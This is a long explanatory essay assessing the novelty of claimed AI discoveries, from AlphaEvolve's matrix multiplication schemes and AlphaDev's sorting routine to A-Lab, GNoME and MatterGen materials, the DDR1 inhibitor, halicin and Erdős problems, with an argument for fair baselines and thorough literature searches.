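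A flip-graph search randomly replaces products in a matrix multiplication scheme without changing the answer or the number of products. After many of these replacements, or flips, two products may have two parts in common, and the search can merge them into one. It uses no neural network. Kauers and Moosbauer used flips to beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026). In February 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the search to symmetric schemes and reached 93 products for 5×5 matrices. AlphaEvolve matched that number three months later. In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025), Kauers and Isaac Wood started from AlphaEvolve's schemes and improved them for several matrix sizes.

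Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that the 4×4 scheme had practical value. Davis (2025) pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that a complex multiplication takes three real ones, so AlphaEvolve's 48 would require between 50 and 144 real multiplications on real matrices. The rational version, which appeared the same month, removed that problem, but additions also count toward the total number of operations. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, put that total at about 8.19n^2.792 for their earlier rational algorithm. Strassen's original method takes about 7n^2.807, so by these formulas the newer algorithm needs fewer operations once the matrices have about 38,000 rows. But Winograd's variant of Strassen's method takes only 6n^2.807, and the newer algorithm needs fewer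 operations than that only when the matrices have more than a billion rows.

### One instruction fewer in a sorting routine

Software sorts long lists by breaking them into short ones, so routines that sort three, four or five items run extremely often. In June 2023 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaDev, another relative of AlphaZero, had found faster versions. AlphaDev wrote them in assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor executes. Its routine for three items had 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark.

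Of the three values A, B and C, the code has already put B and C in order, so that B is no larger than C. The older routine took the smaller of A and C, copied it to another register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots), and compared it with B to find the smallest of the three. AlphaDev left out the copy, so the register still held A and the comparison gave the smaller of A and B. This is also the smallest of all three, because B is no larger than C.

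Some researchers thought the deletion was easy to find. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, posted that GPT-4 had found the same one when he prompted it. This is a useful but imperfect control, because he already knew that the routine contained an instruction that could be deleted, and knowing that can remove most of the difficulty.

A second criticism concerns DeepMind's claim of lower latency, or shorter running time, than the best human benchmarks. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) compares the running time of a plain C++ routine for sorting three items with that of AlphaDev's routine. In one run, the plain routine took 260,922 nanoseconds and AlphaDev's took 272,347. Excluding the 75,740 nanoseconds each spent reading the data, AlphaDev's routine was about 6% slower. Two newer compilers turn the C++ routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's.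 A longer routine can be faster because modern processors execute several instructions at once and can often copy a register in almost no time. A single run on one online machine is weak evidence about speed in general, but it shows that a routine can beat a benchmark without beating everything a good programmer could write.

Human engineers had also worked on this problem. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020) compares many small sorters inside larger sorting programs. Specialist work like this belongs in the baseline along with the standard library.

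DeepMind's case rests on LLVM's C++ standard library, whose maintainers accepted routines that AlphaDev had learned from scratch, without human sorting code. Experts had worked on that library for years without making this saving, so the result was new to the library's code, but nobody has established that assembly programmers didn't already know it. Its practical value varies. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that the best combination of quick sort and AlphaDev's routines ran about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 items, but the advantage shrank as the lists grew.

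### FunSearch and bin packing

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called best fit chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, used a language model to evolve a short function that scores the bins for each new item.

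DeepMind's 2023 paper in *Nature* compared best fit with FunSearch's function on streams of 5,000 items whose sizes followed a lopsided (Weibull) distribution. Best fit used 3.98% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's function used 0.68% more. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its 2023 work with language models as producing "new and provably correct knowledge". That description fits FunSearch's results in pure mathematics, but the bin-packing result is a score on test streams, and the ranking can reverse on a different stream.

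In an invented example, bins hold 10 units and items arrive with sizes 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2. The 6 and the 5 need separate bins, which leaves gaps of 4 and 5. Best fit puts the 3 with the 6 and the 4 with the 5, then has to open a third bin for the 2. A rule that avoids leaving a gap of 1 would put the 3 with the 5, the 4 with the 6, and the 2 with the 5 and 3, filling two bins exactly. If the sizes are instead 6, 5, 3, 5 and 1, best fit fills two bins exactly, while the other rule puts the 3 with the first 5 and needs a third bin for the second 5. The rule that avoids gaps of 1 is better only if items of size 1 are rare.

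Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested heuristics evolved by language models on a large suite of bin-packing problems. These heuristics clearly beat hand-designed ones on the kind of problem used to train them, but most did not generalize to other distributions. Two were so specialized that they ranked eighth and tenth on average across the suite. One did generalize, so the method does not always produce narrow heuristics.

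FunSearch's gain on the Weibull streams was real, but best fit is a general-purpose rule, and a fairer comparison would be with an algorithm that a person had tuned to the same streams. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) presents such algorithms, which are simpler than the evolved ones and perform better. It also argues that nobody had seriously studied these streams before. If that is right, the problem was neglected, and beating the standard rules on it is little evidence of how difficult the discovery was.

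### GPT-5 Pro and the step size of gradient descent

Gradient descent finds the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly moving downhill:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ)

Here ∇f is the slope and η is the step size. If the function is convex, or bowl-shaped, and L limits how quickly its slope can change, the method converges for any step size below 2/L. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) examines whether the curve of the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on is also convex, meaning that no step lowers the function by more than the step before it.

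The first version of that paper proved that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1/L and that it can fail to be convex above 1.75/L, but left the range between them open. A simple function shows what goes wrong with large steps. Let f(x) = x²/2 when x is at most 1 and f(x) = x − 1/2 beyond that, so L = 1, and start at x = −1.8, where f is 1.62.

| Step size | f after one step | f after two steps | First drop | Second drop |
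|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.101 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
| 1.75 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1.9 | 1.12 | 0.039 | 0.50 | 1.08 |

At 1.9, the first step overshoots the bottom and lands on the straight part of the function, so the second drop is larger than the first and the curve is not convex. At 1.75, the two drops are equal.

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 Pro had improved the paper's result. Given the first version, the model proved that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which closes two thirds of the gap. But the human researchers had already posted a second version that closed the entire gap by proving convexity up to 1.75/L. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (Le, 2025) later described this threshold as tight.

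The theorem for 1.75/L includes the one for 1.5/L, so GPT-5 Pro's result improved only on the first version and was not new relative to the published record. A model that had copied the second version would probably have arrived at 1.75/L, so the weaker bound is some reason to think that GPT-5 Pro worked out its own proof. It is less clear how hard this was, because there was no history of failed attempts to compare the result with. The researcher who describes the problem in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* says that, as far as he and the original paper's authors know, nobody had studied the question before.

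### What makes a baseline fair

The baseline has to come from the same setting as the new result. For matrix multiplication, this means the same number system, the same rule about whether entries commute, and the same standard of exactness. For a sorting routine, it means choosing in advance whether to count instructions or measure time, and on which processors. For a heuristic, it means tuning the new heuristic and the baseline to the same data and testing both on it.

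The two sides should also have had similar search effort. Otherwise a gain may come from extra computing power, or from a better conventional method that the developers built along the way. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues show how to separate these effects in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They worked on the exponent for extremely large matrices, previously bounded by 2.371339. The best method for lowering this bound involves a hard optimization problem, and any feasible solution gives a valid bound.

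Dupont and colleagues first built their own optimizer, using gradient descent on parallel hardware. This let them solve a larger version of the problem, with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimizer, which brought the total gain to about 0.000162 and the bound to 2.371177. About 60% of the gain therefore came before AlphaEvolve was involved. OpenAI's 2026 bound of 9/4 is far lower, but this way of dividing the credit remains a good model. Its weakness is that the designers chose how much effort to put into the first optimizer. Running it longer, or having people tune it for as long as AlphaEvolve did, would make a stricter control.

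Few announcements allow even this much comparison. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, and that for some matrix sizes they seeded the starting program with their own ideas. They also applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Davis complained that DeepMind had published the statements of only the 13 problems it improved. One of these was the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, and Davis asked whether the team had tried other dimensions and failed. He also asked for the human time, the number of attempts with different settings and the computing resources behind both successes and failures. Without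 the number of attempts, nobody can give the control the same budget.

Finally, developers should compare the system's result with the best human result, which may not be the most famous one. Textbooks and earlier AI papers are poor guides to it. Alexandre Sedoglavic, one of the mathematicians who made the 4×4 scheme rational, maintains an online catalogue of fast matrix multiplication schemes, and other fields have similar lists. But a catalogue can miss a paper in a journal that few specialists read, so developers should also search the literature in other languages and ask people who work on the problem. Because records can change during a project, they should repeat the search just before the announcement and include newer versions of the paper that the system set out to improve.

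## Chemistry, from new materials to drug candidates

To check that a substance is new, someone has to find out what is in the sample, a step that games and algorithms mostly don't need. Chemists usually infer this from indirect measurements, then decide whether the result counts as the same substance as one already on record. For inorganic crystals, the main record is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has about 200,000 entries. A search there can miss a match because databases differ in how they describe the same crystal.

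### A robot laboratory and 41 compounds

A-Lab, which the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder runs at Berkeley, uses robots to make inorganic powders and automatically selects what to try next. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. They corrected the paper in 2026 and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

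People set the rules for choosing targets. They started from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and kept compounds that were labeled theoretical, meaning absent from the ICSD, and calculated to be stable or very nearly so. They then dropped every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 should survive in air, and from these the team chose the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

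For each target, A-Lab then worked through a loop:

1. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, mostly by analogy with similar known compounds. Another model proposed a temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. An X-ray instrument scanned the product for eight minutes.
4. Neural networks compared the scan with the patterns of known crystals and with the calculated pattern of the target, and a second program refined the estimate of how much of each was present.
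5. If the target made up half the product or less, another algorithm used the reactions seen so far to propose a new recipe.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds counted as successes in the corrected paper. The last step of the loop produced the other six and improved the yield of three more. For example, early recipes for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled because the powders first formed two compounds whose further reaction would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different compound, whose further reaction would release 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

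### How a known mixture can pass for a new crystal

A crystal is a stack of repeating layers of atoms. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, the reflections from successive layers reinforce one another at certain angles and cancel at others, producing a pattern of peaks. The peaks' angles depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a powder by Rietveld refinement, an analyst proposes a structure or a mixture of structures, calculates its pattern, and adjusts the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one.

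Disorder complicates the comparison. Two metals of similar size and charge often share one kind of site in a crystal at random, in almost any proportion. The ICSD can describe such a site as three quarters magnesium and one quarter nickel, for example. The calculations behind the Materials Project have to put one whole atom on every site, so they represent the same mixture as an ordered pattern of magnesium and nickel. The ordered pattern has lower symmetry and often a larger repeating unit, so a program comparing the two descriptions can easily classify them as different crystals.

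One of A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, is an example of how this affects the evidence. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, with metal atoms at the corners and face centres of a cube and oxygen atoms between them. In the predicted compound, nickel occupies the corners and magnesium the face centres, whereas in an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, every metal site has a three-in-four chance of holding magnesium.

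Now slice the cube into layers half a cube apart. In the ordered crystal, one layer has a nickel and a magnesium for each cube, and the next has two magnesiums. At an angle of about 21.1°, X-rays from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step, so their contributions subtract. An atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its electrons, 28 for nickel and 12 for magnesium, which makes 16 for an average site in the mixture. The oxygen atoms cancel in both cases, which leaves:

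ordered: (28 + 12) − (12 + 12) = 16

disordered: (16 + 16) − (16 + 16) = 0

The ordered crystal should therefore have a peak at 21.1°, and the disordered one should not. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found no such peak in A-Lab's pattern. The size of the cube also fits the mixture. Its edge measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's sample, so by interpolation about a quarter of the sample's metal is nickel. Chemists have studied this series of mixtures for years. Szymanski and colleagues had predicted the ordered compound, but the structure file they supplied for the sample had the metals in random positions.

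High temperatures favor the disordered mixture because random arrangements have higher entropy, which lowers their free energy as the temperature rises. For three parts magnesium to one part nickel at 1,000 °C, ideal random mixing lowers the free energy by about 0.031 electronvolts per atom. The stability calculations assume absolute zero, where this advantage disappears, so they can show an ordered structure as stable even when the disordered one forms in a furnace.

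### The re-analysis by Leeman and colleagues

Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, posted a preprint analyzing the A-Lab results on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the *Nature* paper appeared. They examined 43 compounds, including two extra ones that the A-Lab team had made with some manual help. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product.

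Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 full successes:

- In 24, the claimed compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing in the data showed the order.
- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly, often missing strong peaks, that it could not identify the sample.
- In eight, the structure used for the fit differed from the predicted one.
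- In three, the compound was already in the literature.

Five of the samples were relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment. Ancient Egyptians used variants of it, and Leeman and colleagues write that people have lost and rediscovered it ever since, "most recently by A-lab". One of the five was predicted to be new because its tin and antimony atoms were ordered. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered structures give almost identical patterns. For another compound, the peak that would have shown the ordering lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

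These cases do not equally support the conclusion that A-Lab made nothing new. The missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ is direct evidence against the predicted order. The X-ray data for the tin compound cannot exclude the order, but the argument is that a known substance explains the data equally well, so nobody should infer an unknown one. That is a reasonable rule for anyone claiming a discovery, but it leaves open whether some samples had an order that nobody measured. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, did not refit all 43 samples, and do not present their fits as definitive.

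They accept that A-Lab made three of the compounds as predicted, but researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate whose recipe A-Lab improved, is the only one whose data drew no objection. It is a rediscovery, and probably the best evidence in the paper of what the system can do, because the models that planned the recipes had no earlier report of it.

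### What the correction changed

Chemists challenged the claim on social media, and the A-Lab team replied that they had meant something else by "novelty", according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues write that the word meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reviewed all the X-ray patterns by hand, and *Nature* sent this analysis to reviewers.

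| | Original paper (2023) | Leeman and colleagues (2024) | Corrected paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 | 3 (one with help by hand) | 36 |
| Inconclusive | none | not counted | 4 |
| New to science | 41 | 0 | no longer claimed |

The missing target is a zinc chromium iron oxide, which the team removed because it had been in the training data by mistake. This contamination went unnoticed until after publication. The paper now also acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. A summary line in at least one online copy still gives 41 novel compounds.

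The two groups still seem far apart, at 36 compounds against three, but part of the gap comes from how they count. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it yields the target in either its ordered or a partly disordered form. By that rule, Mg₃NiO₄ is one of the two extra successes made with manual help. Leeman and colleagues count the same powder as a known mixture. They reject the looser rule because order affects properties such as magnetism and conductivity, so an ordered and a disordered crystal can be different materials in practice.

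The disagreement over other samples is about what they contain. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that a model fits each of their 36 patterns well only if it includes the target. Leeman and colleagues explained one of these patterns, for a barium zirconium tin oxide, with two known compounds and two leftover starting materials. Measuring which elements are in each grain or doing X-ray work on single crystals would help settle such cases. Chemistry journals and societies usually ask for composition measurements when someone reports a new material, and a powder pattern does not provide them.

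A-Lab is still useful for making materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that it now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But if every identification needs an expert, the expert limits the speed of the whole process, as Leeman and colleagues pointed out in 2024. To measure how much the planning software adds, someone could give the same targets to a chemist, or to a rule that always picks the most common ingredients, and allow each the same 353 attempts.

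### GNoME's 384,870 stable crystals

A-Lab's team also checked its targets against calculations by Google DeepMind, which published a much larger claim in *Nature* at the same time. DeepMind's GNoME system used neural networks to propose crystals and predict their energies, then checked promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations. A crystal counts as stable in this kind of work if no combination of other substances with the same overall composition has a lower energy. DeepMind reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals. Fewer were stable when the new structures were also compared with one another, and the database of those that DeepMind considered stable has 384,870 entries. The paper called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

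Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, tested that description against three requirements. A predicted compound should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds. It should be credible, meaning a chemist could expect to make it. It should also show some evidence of utility, because in their field a compound counts as a material only if it has some function. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three.

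To test novelty, they drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 and searched the ICSD for each. All ten had a known counterpart, usually with higher symmetry. In most cases the difference arose because GNoME had placed metals in an ordered pattern when they would almost certainly mix. One entry, for example, contained both hafnium and zirconium, which are chemically so similar that they would share sites. A counterpart could also contain different elements. GNoME's database has a compound of actinium, thallium, phosphorus and sulphur whose counterpart has lanthanum and rubidium in place of actinium and thallium. The actinium version would be a new compound if someone made it, but a chemist could have proposed it by substituting similar elements from the periodic table.

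All ten sampled entries had known counterparts, which is striking, but the sample is small. If a quarter of the entries on the list had no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. The list could therefore contain tens of thousands of unfamiliar structures. Cheetham and Seshadri expect it to include some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not yet found one.

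They also compared GNoME's whole database with the ICSD. Crystallographers sort crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups, and two of these account for about 16% of the known structures in the ICSD but only a little over 2% of those in GNoME's database. The four most common groups in GNoME's database all lack a centre of symmetry and make up about a third of its entries, whereas the ICSD has only one such group among its top 24, with 1% of structures. Imposing an artificial order on mixed metals lowers the symmetry in this way. This test could be run on any list of predicted crystals before publication, because it needs no experiments or case-by-case judgement.

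Cheetham and Seshadri questioned the credibility of entries such as TbSmF₃₀, which has far more fluorine than its two metals can bind and contains whole fluorine molecules. More than 41,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium, and are unlikely to have much practical use. Their objection about utility is partly about terminology. They would call the list "proposed compounds" because DeepMind had shown calculations for a few possible battery materials but no measured function for the rest. According to Silicon Republic, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stood by "all claims" in the paper.

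Some of GNoME's predictions have come true. DeepMind took its copy of the ICSD in 2021, and chemists later made compounds that GNoME had predicted without having seen them. Leeman and colleagues agree that this counts as a success. These rediscoveries are a test with held-back answers, and they show that the calculations can find real compounds. They don't give a success rate, because chemists choose what to make and tend to choose what they already expect to exist. *From prediction to realization*, a review of the field, reports that laboratories had made several hundred of the millions of AI-identified stable structures by publication.

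### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen came after this criticism, and its developers tried to address it. GNoME proposes candidates and filters them, while MatterGen generates a crystal to fit a requested property. It starts from a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step, as image generators do with pixels. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, count a structure as new if it matches nothing in a reference set of 850,384 ordered and 117,652 disordered structures. According to Microsoft's *MatterGen*, the matching program also checks whether two ordered structures could be versions of the same disordered crystal. That rule would catch many of the errors in the A-Lab paper.

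For a laboratory test, the team generated 8,192 structures for each of four target values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists being squeezed. Automatic filters narrowed the 32,768 structures to 75, and experts picked four of those by inspection. One of the four could be made, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆). The team reported that the two metals in the sample were mixed at random. Microsoft called the compound a "novel material".

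Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound was already known. French chemists described a tantalum chromium oxide with equal parts of the two metals in 1971, and a Soviet group published its structure in 1972. Microsoft's compound has the same structure, although this is hard to see from the published coordinates because one description is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other. Microsoft's reference set contains the 1972 structure, and the training data contain three ordered versions of the same compound.

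The 1972 compound has one chromium atom for each tantalum atom and MatterGen's has two, but chromium and tantalum oxides mix across a wide range of proportions, which chemists had mapped decades ago. A rule that compares only structures with the same composition would miss this relationship. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem elsewhere in their paper, noting that some structures they count as distinct could be alloys of the same elements in different proportions.

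Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's X-ray data and got a composition with 43% tantalum among the metal atoms, between the 33% that MatterGen proposed and the 50% of the older compound. Microsoft's fit set atomic vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens some peaks more than others, so leaving it out distorts the fitted proportions of the metals. Juelsholt also found more leftover chromium oxide, 10% of the sample by weight instead of 2%. This roughly accounts for the chromium missing from the main phase, since a sample with 10% chromium oxide and a main phase with 43% tantalum has about 1.8 chromium atoms for each tantalum, close to the two in the target. The new composition is also uncertain. Juelsholt did not have full details of the instrument and recommends measuring the sample again.

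A new mixture could still be a discovery if its exact proportions gave it a better property. Here the older compound seems to be better, with a reported bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals against 169 for Microsoft's. The figure of 169 is generous, because it is the highest of four measurements. Zeni and colleagues justify using it by saying that the powder sample was probably not fully dense. It is within 20% of the requested 200, while the average of the four measurements, 158, is 21% below.

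The synthesized oxide is thus at most a new point in a known series. MatterGen's rediscoveries, which come from the same kind of test as GNoME's, are better evidence of its ability. Of the 32,768 structures it generated for the bulk modulus test, 101, or about 0.3%, matched crystals that experimenters had already made but that were absent from the training set. That percentage is a lower bound on the share of structures that someone could make, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The team calculated the bulk modulus for 95 of the 101 matches and found that it differed from the requested value by 23 gigapascals on average.

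### The DDR1 inhibitor and ponatinib

Drug candidates are usually easier to identify than new materials, because chemists can purify a small molecule and determine its structure with little doubt. Disputes are more often about how much the molecule differs from known ones.

In 2019 Alex Zhavoronkov and colleagues at Insilico Medicine reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that a generative model had designed inhibitors of DDR1 in 21 days. DDR1 is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins, and researchers suspect that it plays a part in fibrosis, the scarring of organs. The company made six of the designed molecules. Four blocked the enzyme in a test tube, and two of these also worked in cells. The team gave the best one to mice and found that its levels in the body over time were suitable for a drug.

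Patrick Walters and Mark Murcko, two experienced drug designers, compared that molecule with known ones in the same journal in 2020. They found it strikingly similar to ponatinib, a marketed leukaemia drug that also blocks DDR1, and pointed out that ponatinib was among the training molecules. The differences were changes that medicinal chemists routinely make to create a variant of a known drug.

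The molecule was new in the sense that, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had reported its exact structure. This kind of novelty is easy to achieve with small molecules, since adding one carbon atom to a drug often yields a structure that no database contains. Patent law also requires that a molecule not be obvious to a specialist. The DDR1 inhibitor's claim to novelty looks much weaker by that standard, because its general shape and its use were both known. Insilico's claim was also largely about speed, and the right control for that would be a medicinal chemist who starts with ponatinib and the same training data and has the same 21 days.

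Walters and Murcko suggested that anyone who publishes a molecule designed by AI should print the most similar molecules from the training set next to it. This takes almost no effort, and it lets readers judge how much the new molecule differs from them without access to the model. If Zeni and colleagues had done the same for crystals, they would probably have found the 1972 oxide before publication.

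### Halicin, a known compound with a new use

Halicin, by contrast, is a molecule that chemists already had and for which an AI system found a use. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported in *Cell* that they had tested 2,335 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then trained a neural network on the results to predict this effect from a molecule's structure. They used the network to score about 6,000 molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates.

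They tested 99 of the top-scoring molecules, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules. This control shows that the network was separating active molecules from inactive ones and that the hits did not simply reflect a library full of antibiotics. The team picked one of the 51 that looked unlike conventional antibiotics and had low predicted toxicity. Other researchers had studied it as a possible treatment for diabetes. The MIT group renamed it halicin and found that it killed many drug-resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

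Halicin was already a known molecule, but the MIT group claimed that nobody knew it was an antibiotic. Searching a structure database can't check that claim. Someone has to search the literature on the molecule's biological effects, where the relevant fact may be a single line in a table of test results. Halicin's structure is also partly familiar. Like the common antibiotic metronidazole, it has a nitro group attached to a ring, so a chemist looking for antibiotics might have thought it worth testing.

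That makes the difficulty of the discovery hard to judge. Laboratories with robots routinely test far more than 6,000 compounds, so one could have found halicin by testing the whole library without AI. The network reduced the number of tests needed, which matters more as the library grows. The same team then scored more than 107 million molecules, too many for any laboratory to test. They tested 23 of these, and eight worked against bacteria.

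Claims about new uses for old drugs have since become common, and several have come from Google's AI co-scientist, a system built on language models. The novelty of such claims is especially hard to verify because drug companies have tested large collections of compounds against bacteria and many other targets for decades and have not published most of the results.

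## The Erdős problems, open on a list and solved in the literature

Mathematicians publish most of their results, but they can still lose track of them. Paul Erdős scattered his problems over more than 1,000 papers and many letters, and people sometimes solved one without knowing he had asked it. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult ones.

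When Bloom marks a problem "open", he means he does not know of a solution. Feng and colleagues quote a similar working definition, in which at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. The label was often out of date even before AI companies took an interest. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, and some of the solutions were years old.

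### The announcement of October 2025

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that in October 2025, GPT-5 led Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University to a published solution of problem 339, which the Erdős problems site listed as open. He and Mark Sellke, a researcher at OpenAI, then sent the model thousands of queries about other problems. Sellke posted on X that they had found solutions to ten problems listed as open and partial progress on eleven more.

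Kevin Weil repeated both numbers but changed the description, calling the ten problems "previously unsolved" and "open for decades". The Decoder pointed out that this made it sound as if the model had produced the proofs itself. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5's answers were references to papers that Bloom had missed, so nobody had to search the literature to refute Weil's claim. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

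The finds corrected the list and could save mathematicians from working on problems that others had already solved. The solutions were hard to find by ordinary means because a paper may solve an Erdős problem in different terminology and never mention Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that literature search was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

The same mistake soon happened again, this time in good faith. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues' agent had found that solution earlier in December.

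Feng and colleagues' agent found a counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so someone searching only research journals would have missed the earlier solution.

### Tao's table of AI contributions

Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI systems had contributed to each Erdős problem. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries on 4 September 2026, when the page was no longer being updated and its latest data were from 30 June.

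| Category | Problems | What the category means |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, comparable work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
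| Literature search | 77 | AI helped to look for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | AI helped to write a formal version of a result |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

A problem can appear in several categories, so adding up the column could count it more than once. The entries also include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so 57 is not a count of complete solutions.

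The first two categories differ only in what people have found in the literature so far. An entry starts under "AI standalone" if nobody knows of comparable work, and moves to "AI alongside literature" when someone finds it. By the end of June, people had found comparable work for 24 of the 81 entries in the two categories, or about 30%. That share is a lower bound, because later searches may find more. Comparable work may also fall short of a full solution, so the share may overstate how many of the results were strict rediscoveries.

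An ordinary paper is harder to correct. Feng and colleagues' January 2026 paper lists problem 281 in a table of solutions that AI systems found by themselves. Elsewhere it lists 281 as one of three problems for which people announced a new solution before finding an earlier one in the literature.

*Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, from The Decoder, summarizes several warnings that Tao attached to the wiki. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones never received serious study. Literature reviews are incomplete and people rarely report failures, so the successes alone don't give a reliable success rate. Tao also noticed that solutions tended to be simpler when AI had done more of the work. He attributed this partly to selection, because people can run an automatic system on hundreds of obscure problems, which often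 have simple answers.

In January 2026 Tao estimated that AI tools could solve 1 or 2% of the roughly 700 open problems, or 7 to 14, with minimal human help. Six months later the standalone category had 57 entries. Even if many of those are incomplete, AI tools quickly exceeded his estimate, though he was judging the tools available in January and the models improved in the meantime.

### Problem 728

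Problem 728 was the first that the site's users regarded as fully solved by AI without an earlier human solution. It asks about whole numbers a, b and n for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

where 5!, for example, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If a is 5, b is 3 and n is 6, the left side is 720 and the right side is 1,440, so the division works. The gap, a + b − n, is 2. Erdős and three co-authors wanted to know how large the gap can be.

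Taken literally, the question is trivial, because if b equals n, both sides are a! · n!, so the division always works and the gap can be any size. A sensible version has to keep a and b well below n, but the site's wording did not make clear what Erdős had intended. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had devised and Aristotle had formalized in Lean. Forum users judged it a partial result because it answered only one version of the question. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument would extend to the version they now considered the right one. The argument did extend, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.

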